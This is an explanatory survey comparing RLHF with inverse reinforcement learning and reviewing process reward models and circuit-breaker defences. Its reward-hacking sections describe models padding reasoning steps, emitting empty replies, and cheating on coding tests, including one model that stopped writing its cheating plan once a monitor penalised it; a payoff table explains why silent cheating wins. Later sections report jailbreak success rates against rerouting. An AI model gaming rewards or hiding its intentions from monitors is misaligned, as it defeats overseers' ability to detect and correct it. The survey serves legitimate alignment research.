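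Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse owner is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A realistic explanation must include many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, without a full proof, that this makes the realistic explanation longer than the useless ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would lead the learner away from the realistic explanation.

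The learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. The maximum-entropy model assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. This rules out the perverse owner and also lets the learner estimate how much the owner minds a broken vase. If the owner takes the detour 95% of the time, the two routes must differ by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, so a broken vase is as bad for the owner as 4.9 moves. But the model also treats any consistent mistake as a preference. The learner would infer the same 4.9 for an owner who doesn't care about the vase but takes the detour just as often because they wrongly believe that the floor near it is wet.

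Evidence from inside a person's head could help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She makes the same call either way, but the calculation behind it differs. Someone who could read that calculation, and knew what each part of it represented, could tell which she wants.

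### The case that RLHF is inverse reinforcement learning

RLHF also infers a hidden reward from what people choose. Its reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this model and the maximum-entropy model are two cases of one formula. A person chooses from a set of options, and the probability of each choice rises exponentially with its reward. (Jeon and colleagues include a factor for how reliably people choose well, which is set to 1 here.)

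| Evidence | Options | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison (Bradley–Terry, used in RLHF) | The two items shown | exp(r(ξ₁)) / [exp(r(ξ₁)) + exp(r(ξ₂))] |
| Demonstration (maximum entropy) | Everything the person could have done | exp(r(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(r(ξ′)) |
| Pressing an off switch | Stopping the robot or letting it continue | exp(r(stop)) / [exp(r(stop)) + exp(r(continue))] |

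The room with the vase has only two routes, so the first two rows are identical there. A learner draws the same conclusion from watching the owner take the detour as from asking which route the owner prefers.

The resemblance extends to the training of the language model. Training has nothing left to improve once the RLHF coefficient, r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the same for every response, because moving probability from one response to another would no longer help. Solving for π gives

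π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum-entropy model again, except that each response starts from its probability under the reference copy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this equation to run inverse reinforcement learning on models trained with RLHF.

Both methods can also treat people's mistakes as preferences. Beigi and colleagues note that reward models often come to favour long answers and answers that agree with the user. If raters consistently choose the longer of two answers because it looks more thorough, the reward model will score length as if people wanted it, just as the maximum-entropy model treats a false belief about a wet floor as love of a vase.

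### The case against

The most visible difference between the two methods is the evidence they learn from. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as learning from experts' demonstrations and RLHF as learning from stated preferences. A rater's judgment shows what the rater approves of when reading a response, which may differ from what they would do or what would benefit them.

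Demonstrations and comparisons each have advantages. Jeon and colleagues tested both in a gridworld where the route to a goal can cross a rug. One comparison between two routes taught the learner that crossing the rug was bad but nothing about the goal, since both routes ended there. One demonstration taught it about both the rug and the goal. But a learner watching a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong conclusion. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater is shown both options. They also became more convenient when the field moved from robots to text, because comparing two essays takes much less time than writing one.

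A shared formula is also weak evidence that one method came from the other. Jeon and colleagues point out that psychologists and economists widely use the same model of noisy choice. Jeon and colleagues also place most work on learning from comparisons in a separate line of research, preference-based reinforcement learning, where some methods never recover a reward. RLHF's developers could have arrived at the formula without inverse reinforcement learning.

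A third objection, which is only partly true, is that RLHF fixes the reward model before training the language model, whereas a cooperative robot keeps learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers can collect new comparisons on the updated model's responses and refine the reward model in rounds. The reward model is then fixed within each round, and developers control how it is updated between rounds.

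The most serious loss is uncertainty about the reward. A cooperative robot assigns a probability to each possible reward, which gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score and doesn't record how many other rewards would have fit the comparisons equally well.

One result in the original work makes this loss look smaller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average of the rewards it considers possible. A single good estimate of the reward would then work as well as tracking the uncertainty. But a deployed assistant can still ask its user a question or wait for approval, and the uncertainty matters then. In the off-switch table, the robot that is 80% confident gains by waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time, while the robot that is certain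 loses by waiting.

A language model trained with RLHF may still accept being switched off, because raters preferred answers that said it would. That acceptance would be a trained habit, which might not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The off-switch game offered a reason to defer that would apply wherever the robot was uncertain and the human was reliable enough.

### A test for renamed adoption

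A useful way to tell whether developers adopted an idea under another name is to ask what its inventors wanted each part to do, and whether the deployed system has a part that does the same job. A shared formula is not enough, since by that test RLHF would also be a renamed theory from economics. Requiring every detail to match would be too strict, because methods change on the way into products.

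| Component | Its job | Present in RLHF? |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a reward from human choices | Replace a reward written by hand | Yes |
| Assuming that people choose better options more often | Cope with human error | Yes |
| Learning the reward from conduct | Learn from what people do without asking them | No |
| A human who teaches deliberately | Convey more than ordinary behaviour would | Yes, since raters know they are giving feedback |
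| Probabilities over many rewards | Give the system a reason to ask and defer | No |
| Learning during use | Correct a mistaken reward | Only between rounds of training |

By this test, RLHF is Ng and Russell's central idea from 2000 under another name. They wanted to extract a reward from human behaviour, and developers now do this at great scale, although the behaviour is a click on the better of two responses. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was meant to make systems safe through their continuing uncertainty about the reward, and RLHF has no equivalent mechanism. The cooperative version remains stalled, so any estimate of adoption times should count the two ideas separately.

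Someone who defines inverse reinforcement learning strictly, as inferring a reward from demonstrations, could reasonably call both ideas stalled. Oddly, developers use demonstrations and infer rewards in the standard training process, but they don't infer the rewards from the demonstrations. They use demonstrations only for imitation, in supervised fine-tuning, and infer rewards only from comparisons, in RLHF.

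### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Several researchers have recently tried to connect the two halves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the field. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal trained a simple classifier to tell demonstrations apart from a model's own responses. The classifier used only eight properties of each response, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The more a response looked like a demonstration, the higher its reward. The researchers refitted the classifier as the model changed, so the reward changed too.

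They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model, using another model as the judge. The percentages show how often each version beat the original model, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The last row suggests that demonstrations contain information that imitation alone misses. With 4,000 demonstrations, the combination scored higher than fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The version with direct preference optimisation won 82.0% of the time, though the margins of error overlap. Despite the title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, so the experiment shows that the method can infer what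 distinguishes one model's answers from another's. It does not show whether the method can infer what people value from their conduct, which is a harder problem.

Other researchers use inverse reinforcement learning as an auditing tool, inferring from a language model's behaviour what its training taught it to pursue. Beigi and colleagues collect responses to the same prompts from a model before and after RLHF. They train a separate network to pick out the single post-RLHF response from a group of pre-RLHF ones, and use the score it learns to assign as an estimate of the reward. The method needs no access to the original reward model or the training records.

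In their tests, the estimated reward correlated with the true one at 0.89 or higher, and models trained on the estimate performed about as well as models trained on the original reward. Beigi and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, to find which features of a response raised its score. The features they linked to reward hacking identified hacked responses with more than 90% precision. Retraining the models to avoid those features reduced the hacking and kept their other abilities within 3% of the original level.

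In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) bring back the uncertainty about the reward that RLHF left out. They used a toxicity classifier as the true reward to train small models to write less toxic text, then tried to infer that reward from the models' responses. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and narrows it with five successive batches of evidence. It infers the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, so in this case inverse reinforcement learning borrowed from RLHF.

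Bou and colleagues also trained fresh models on the inferred rewards. After one batch, the distribution was still wide, and a model trained on its average learned to hack the reward by wandering off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly to avoid toxic words. From the second batch on, training on the inferred reward cut toxicity about as well as training on the true one. The method was also less certain about text unlike its training data, so an auditor could see where not to trust it. Supporters of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had hoped for practical benefits of this kind. But the largest model had about 1 billion parameters, and the method had to find only one, fairly simple reward.

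An audit of a frontier model would face the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test could give the same responses as one that would behave well anyway, and an auditor with only those responses couldn't tell them apart. Unlike someone inferring a poker player's motives from her play, a developer can also examine the model's internal calculations. Beigi and colleagues accept the ambiguity and look only for a reward that accounts for the change RLHF produced. Their method doesn't yet examine the internals of the model under audit, because their sparse autoencoder is applied to the network that estimates the reward.

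## Process reward models, and the view that simpler rewards beat them

Because a process reward model scores each step of a response, it can show where a solution goes wrong.

To build a process reward model, researchers have a language model write solutions to many problems, one step per line, and have people mark each step as right or wrong. They then fine-tune another language model to predict the mark a step would get, given the problem and the earlier steps. An outcome reward model learns from a single label per solution, usually whether the final answer is correct.

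Developers can use step scores for ranking or for training. In ranking, a language model writes many solutions to a problem and the system returns the one that scores best, without changing the model. In training, the scores become rewards, and thousands of updates push the model towards whatever outputs earn them. The scores need to be more accurate for training because it amplifies any mistakes in them.

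### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Besides wrong answers, they counted trace errors, which are mistakes in the reasoning behind a correct answer. For example, one solution correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but it doubled his daily total of 6 because "there are 2 days in a day".

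To train the process reward model, annotators marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
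| Reward for correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models rewarded for correct answers got almost as many answers right as models trained to imitate human solutions, but with more faulty reasoning. The outcome reward model closed most of that gap without any step labels. Its scores agreed with the human step marks 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that this might hold only in subjects like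 math, where a faulty step rarely leads to the right answer. The trace-error figures are also too noisy to separate the last two rows.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger experiment at OpenAI with models fine-tuned from GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. To score a solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that its steps were correct. Steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.20 give a score of 0.19, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

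*Let's Verify Step by Step* reports a test on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

However, the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the process model's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that had looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with small models and identical solutions, in which their large process reward model replaced human labellers. Step labels produced better results than outcome labels at every training set size. They also did better on recent exam questions in math, physics and chemistry, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

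This is strong evidence that step labels help with ranking, but it doesn't directly show whether they help with training, because the researchers deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged.

### The safety argument

Both groups thought that process feedback would also make AI safer. Lightman and colleagues argued that a good outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour, and a model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit the difference. Step rewards directly encourage reasoning that people can follow and have approved. Safer methods sometimes reduce a system's performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment the tax was negative, because the safer method also gave better answers, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt process feedback.

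Uesato and colleagues made a separate argument about tampering. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could learn to steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage the manipulation.

Experiments on grade-school math can't test this argument, because the model has no user to manipulate when it solves a word problem. Uesato and colleagues expected the choice of feedback to matter more in other subjects, where bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome.

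### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, then dropped them. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, whether a step is correct is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training process.

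DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking answers and could help guide a search for solutions, but their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computing they required. DeepSeek adds in the supplement that these failures don't show that the approach can't produce a good reasoning model. The supplement gives no figures for the attempt, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly DeepSeek tested the approach.

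The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, both outcome and process, for reasoning tasks and used automatic checks of answers and code instead. Trained with these checks and a small formatting rule, the experimental model R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a difficult math competition. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep a model from discovering better ones. If so, rewarding only steps that people approve of could hold a model back even if every step were scored perfectly.

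Other developers have disclosed less. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced in January 2025 that its Kimi k1.5 model did not use process reward models. The company presented this as a simplification and didn't describe a failed attempt. Alibaba's Qwen team has publicly released process reward models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no account like DeepSeek's, so outsiders can't tell whether they rejected the method, never tried it at scale or still use it.

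The research literature fits DeepSeek's experience. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among answers. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and step scores may lead to severe reward hacking.

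### How a model can game step scores

Reinforcement learning normally maximises total reward, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the objective for step rewards as the expected sum of the scores. If every correct step scores 0.9, a solution with three useful steps earns 2.7, while one with ten trivial steps, such as restating the question, earns 9.0. Because the trivial steps contain no errors, the process reward model can score each one correctly and still reward padding.

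Researchers have tried other ways of combining the scores. The table applies each method to the same two solutions and to a third whose second step is wrong.

| Rule | Ten trivial steps (0.9 each) | Three useful steps (0.9 each) | Second step wrong (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Clipping at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
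| Difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so steps that score above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it earn a negative reward. Under the difference rule, each step earns its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step earns only the reward for the answer. The rewards from any step before the last onward then add up to that step's own score, so adding extra steps later doesn't raise the total. In the last column, the total is 0.9 from the first step but only 0.2 from the wrong one, so training still discourages the mistake.

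The minimum, clipping and difference rules remove the incentive to pad a solution, but favouring useful steps over trivial ones requires a separate reward for the correct answer. The product favours the shorter solution here, but it would also penalise a long solution that needed every step.

### Controlled tests of the fixes

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) tested clipping and the difference rule on small Qwen models, adding step scores to a reward for the correct answer. In the main runs, a correct answer earned 5 points, which isn't enough to prevent padding in the example above. Three useful steps and a correct answer would earn 7.7, less than the 9.0 for ten trivial steps and a wrong answer.

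Their model did learn to pad. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" without carrying them out, and these scored above 0.9. It then added short, empty steps until its total reached 146. The table gives accuracy on MATH for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
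| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and differences between scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, clipping and differences | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the end of the first pass through the data, and accuracy fell further after that. The fixes prevented the collapse, but the best of them beat the plain answer check by less than one point.

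Gao and colleagues also tried the method DeepSeek used to normalise step scores in DeepSeekMath, which came a year before R1. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the data to 12.4% after five. Since DeepSeek had already trained with step scores, its later decision against using them is closer to a reversal than to a stall.

The step labels may have contributed to these poor results. Gao and colleagues had no human labels, so they let a model continue from each step eight times and marked the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A pointless step passes this test easily, because the model can ignore it and still solve the problem.

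Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Stop Summation* by training their process reward model on the human labels that OpenAI had released. Training with summed scores still collapsed at step 25, because the model still had an incentive to pile up high-scoring steps. By step 80, the average over five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

Switching to an approximate minimum worked much better. The table shows averages over the same benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

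| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum form | 49.3% |
| Step scores, with correct answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Models trained with step scores also reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps needed with the answer check. This suggests that DeepSeek's conclusion depended partly on how it combined the scores, which the R1 paper doesn't explain.

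The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all of its lead over the answer check comes from one benchmark, a 40-question contest, and the lead averages less than one point on the other four. For the study's two other models, the gains were spread more evenly across the benchmarks. Each result also comes from the run's best saved checkpoint, which helps a method that breaks down later in training.

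The version trained on step scores alone broke down at training step 270. The model began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without access to what comes next, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when step scores are the only reward, although the minimum form delays it.

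### What an answer check misses

A theoretical result supports the simpler reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, the extra data needed to learn from outcomes rather than steps is at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the task. That factor can still be large. If it were the square of the length, a task with 100 steps could need 10,000 times as much data.

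The same work shows that a system able to check final answers can use them to compute good step rewards. The reward for a step is its advantage, or how much it changes the chance of success. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 60% gets a reward of 0.2, and a trivial step gets about zero. On this view, human step labels add little information beyond what enough attempts and an answer key can provide.

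On hard problems, though, all the attempts may fail. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it sampled 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶).

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured how common this is. A 7-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 41.7% of MATH problems and on 79.2% of a harder set. One pass of training on correct answers lowered these figures only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

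Their method uses the answer check when the sampled answers include both right and wrong ones, and uses step scores only when all of them are wrong. They report that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

This limits the influence of the step scores, but the method applies them where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that process reward models were reasonably accurate on MATH and much less accurate on the harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. The method also credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. It compares these sums within the group, which cancels any bonus that every answer shares. A padded answer still has larger sums than a short one, so some incentive to pad remains.

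### The return of step checking

Developers can't grade a proof by checking its final answer, because the answer is known from the start and only the reasoning is in question. Step checking returned in 2025 largely because they wanted models that could write proofs. Uesato and colleagues had expected something like this in 2022, when they recommended process feedback for tasks without a reliable and complete measure of success, and outcome feedback for the rest.

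One approach uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference in a proof written in a formal language. If a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof, each step follows from the ones before it, and padding can't make an invalid proof valid. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with a reward for proofs that Lean accepts, and released the weights in April 2025. This solves the problem of judging steps only for formal proofs. The model was also a specialised theorem prover, so its release doesn't count as frontier deployment.

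Another approach is to train a language model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and scores the whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Another model checks whether the listed problems are real, because the verifier could otherwise earn reward by inventing problems. DeepSeek used the verifier's scores to train the model that writes the proofs, and kept improving the verifier as the proofs got harder.

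DeepSeek reported using the same data and reward method to train a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which it offered to users for a limited time from December 2025. Less than a year after the R1 paper, the company had addressed each of its own objections. It scored whole proofs so that it didn't have to define steps, trained a model to do the scoring, and accepted the extra work of updating that model. This justified its caveat about the failed attempt.

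This can fairly be described as a partial adoption of process reward models under another name. The verifier grades reasoning, which was the original purpose of such models, but the proof writer gets one score per proof and no separate reward for each step. Step-by-step rewards still have no documented use in a frontier model.

Rubrics are loosely related to process reward models. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular request, and a language model grades each response against it. Moonshot AI used rubrics to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and DeepSeek used them to train V3.2 on general tasks. Like step labels, rubrics break a judgement into parts, but the parts are usually qualities of the finished response, such as whether it mentions a drug's side effects.

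### The dispute over rewarding written reasoning

Reasoning models now write long chains of thought before they answer, and developers read these for signs of misconduct. Many safety researchers advise against rewarding or penalising the content of a chain of thought, because a model could learn to leave out evidence of misconduct. This advice seems to contradict the argument OpenAI's researchers made in 2023.

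The best-known evidence also comes from OpenAI. In March 2025, a team led by Bowen Baker, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, described a reasoning model trained on coding tasks. The model had learned to make tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote down its plan to do so. The team then penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

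Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and a monitor deducts 1 point if the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat.

| Behaviour | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with the plan written down | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, with no written plan | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the model has no reason to hide its plan, so the developer can catch it, but the penalty makes silent cheating the best policy. The penalty would work if the model had to write down its plan in order to cheat, so the danger grows as models get better at reasoning without visible text. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent what happens inside the network, particularly where a model might deceive.

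The conflict with the original safety argument is partial. In the example, the model hides its plan because it still earns a reward for passing the tests. The original proposal would remove the incentive to cheat by rewarding approved steps instead of outcomes. But the training methods that have worked best since then include some reward for correct answers, and Cheng and colleagues found that step scores alone eventually led to hacking. Combining step scores with rewards for correct answers gives the model a reason to hide its plan again.

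The effect of a process reward also depends on what it grades. Penalizing invalid algebra steps encourages the model to do the algebra correctly, whereas penalizing sentences that reveal a bad intention encourages it to leave those sentences out. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it explained that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor the model's thinking. That rules out penalizing sentences for revealing bad intentions but leaves open whether OpenAI grades steps for correctness.

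The tampering argument holds up better because it concerns judging actions before their consequences are known. A developer can judge an agent's emails or file changes this way without judging its private reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone also has drawbacks. R1-Zero's reasoning, constrained only in format, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced performance. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a safety reward that scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. Critics consider this kind of reward riskier than scoring steps for correctness, which DeepSeek had rejected.

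Proof verifiers largely avoid the dilemma. The proof is part of the answer, so a developer can grade every line of it without rewarding or penalising the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

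## Representation rerouting, and the view that it did not hold up under testing

Representation rerouting trains a model by targeting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, whereas process and outcome rewards are based on the text itself.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state or representation, and passes it to the next layer. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and much of its meaning is in the arrow's direction.

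Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves it able to write the harmful text. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the refusal, can still elicit that text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed interrupting the writing itself. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain hidden states to produce harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so training that scrambles those states would stop it from finishing them. They called this family of methods circuit breakers and their main version representation rerouting.

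### The two-part loss

Rerouting needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary conversations. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model, run both copies on the same text and compare their hidden states. Training then reduces

L = c_s · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c_r · ‖k − k′‖

where h is the original model's hidden state on a harmful text, h′ is the new model's hidden state on the same text, and k and k′ are the corresponding states on an ordinary text. The cosine, h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖), measures how closely two arrows agree in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The second term is the straight-line distance between k and k′.

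Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers and that the original state on a harmful text was (3, 4).

| New state | h·h′ | Cosine | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | 0 |

The new model begins as a copy of the original, so it starts in the first row, and training pushes it towards the third. Taking the maximum with 0 removes any incentive to go further. A state pointing in the opposite direction would still contain the original information with its signs flipped. On ordinary text, the second term would penalize the same move from (3, 4) to (4, 3) by √2, or about 1.41.

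The weights c_s and c_r change during training. At step t of T, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T, where α sets the overall strength. For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weights began near 10 and 0, reached 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and ended at 5 and 5. Training therefore focuses at first on disrupting the harmful states and gradually shifts weight toward preserving the ordinary ones. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

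A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that rerouting is supposed to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues deleted the requests from some of their harmful examples and kept only the replies. This reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also included refusals among the ordinary texts. Without these, the model resisted attacks better but lost some of its general ability. The method grew out of an unlearning technique that pushes hidden states towards a random direction, but aiming for a right angle made training more stable.

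### The first results

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, some of which assumed access to the model's internals. The percentages below show how often each model complied. The last two columns give a conversation score out of 10 and an average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Plain requests | Average of all ten | Worst of the ten | Conversation | Knowledge and reasoning |
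|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against one attack | 16.5% | 31.7% | 68.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B with rerouting | 4.9% | 9.8% | 23.3% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 38.1% | 91.2% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B with rerouting | 1.2% | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 8.21 | 71.9 |

Rerouting cut compliance with harmful requests by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama, with almost no loss of ability. Training Mistral against one particular attack protected it less and reduced its ability much more. Rerouting had similar effects on a model that reads images, where compliance under attack fell from 91% to 14%, and on one that operates software tools, where it fell from 82% to 14%.

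Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 8B that combines rerouting with other ways of controlling hidden states. Zou and colleagues reported that it reduced harmful output by a factor of about 100. The averages in the table give a factor of 48, and nine of Cygnet's ten results were zero. Because Cygnet used several methods, its results don't show how much rerouting contributed.

Zou and colleagues' boldest claim was that the method would work even against attacks nobody had thought of yet. They called it "attack-agnostic" and presented it as a way out of the cycle in which defenders patch one attack and attackers invent another. None of the ten tests were used in training, which gives the claim some support. But a defence can do well against attacks that predate it and still fail against people who study it for weaknesses. The researchers also limited their claim to single-turn conversations and to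 content that a model should never produce.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers", which introduced representation rerouting, reports an experiment that showed another limit. Separate models were trained on six categories of harm, and each was tested on all six. Protection was strongest in the category a model had trained on, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well than training on a broad one. A developer would therefore still need to foresee the kinds of harm to train against, though not every attack.

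### Later tests and the case for a partial safeguard

Later evaluations found the method less robust than the original paper had reported. As early as July 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* concluded that the first assessment "may be overestimated". Outsiders could check the claims so quickly because the inventors had published their code and models and helped with the evaluation. Few safeguards in commercial products get such scrutiny, so a published method can look weaker than a secret one just because more people have tried to break it.

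A safeguard that sometimes fails can still be useful. Suppose one layer of protection lets through 5 harmful answers in 100, and rerouting stops half of the harmful answers that reach it. If the two fail independently, 2.5 in 100 get through. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a determined attacker would look for a prompt that defeats both.

The best evidence for this defence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed texts about hazardous biology. The models lacked this knowledge but could still use it if the prompt supplied it. They did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. Filtered models that had also undergone rerouting resisted giving the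 answers. Each method made up for a weakness in the other, although no combination withstood every test.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that rerouting quickly stopped working when they trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text with no hazardous biology in it, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. A company that kept training its model after rerouting would have to check whether the protection still worked and might have to reapply it.

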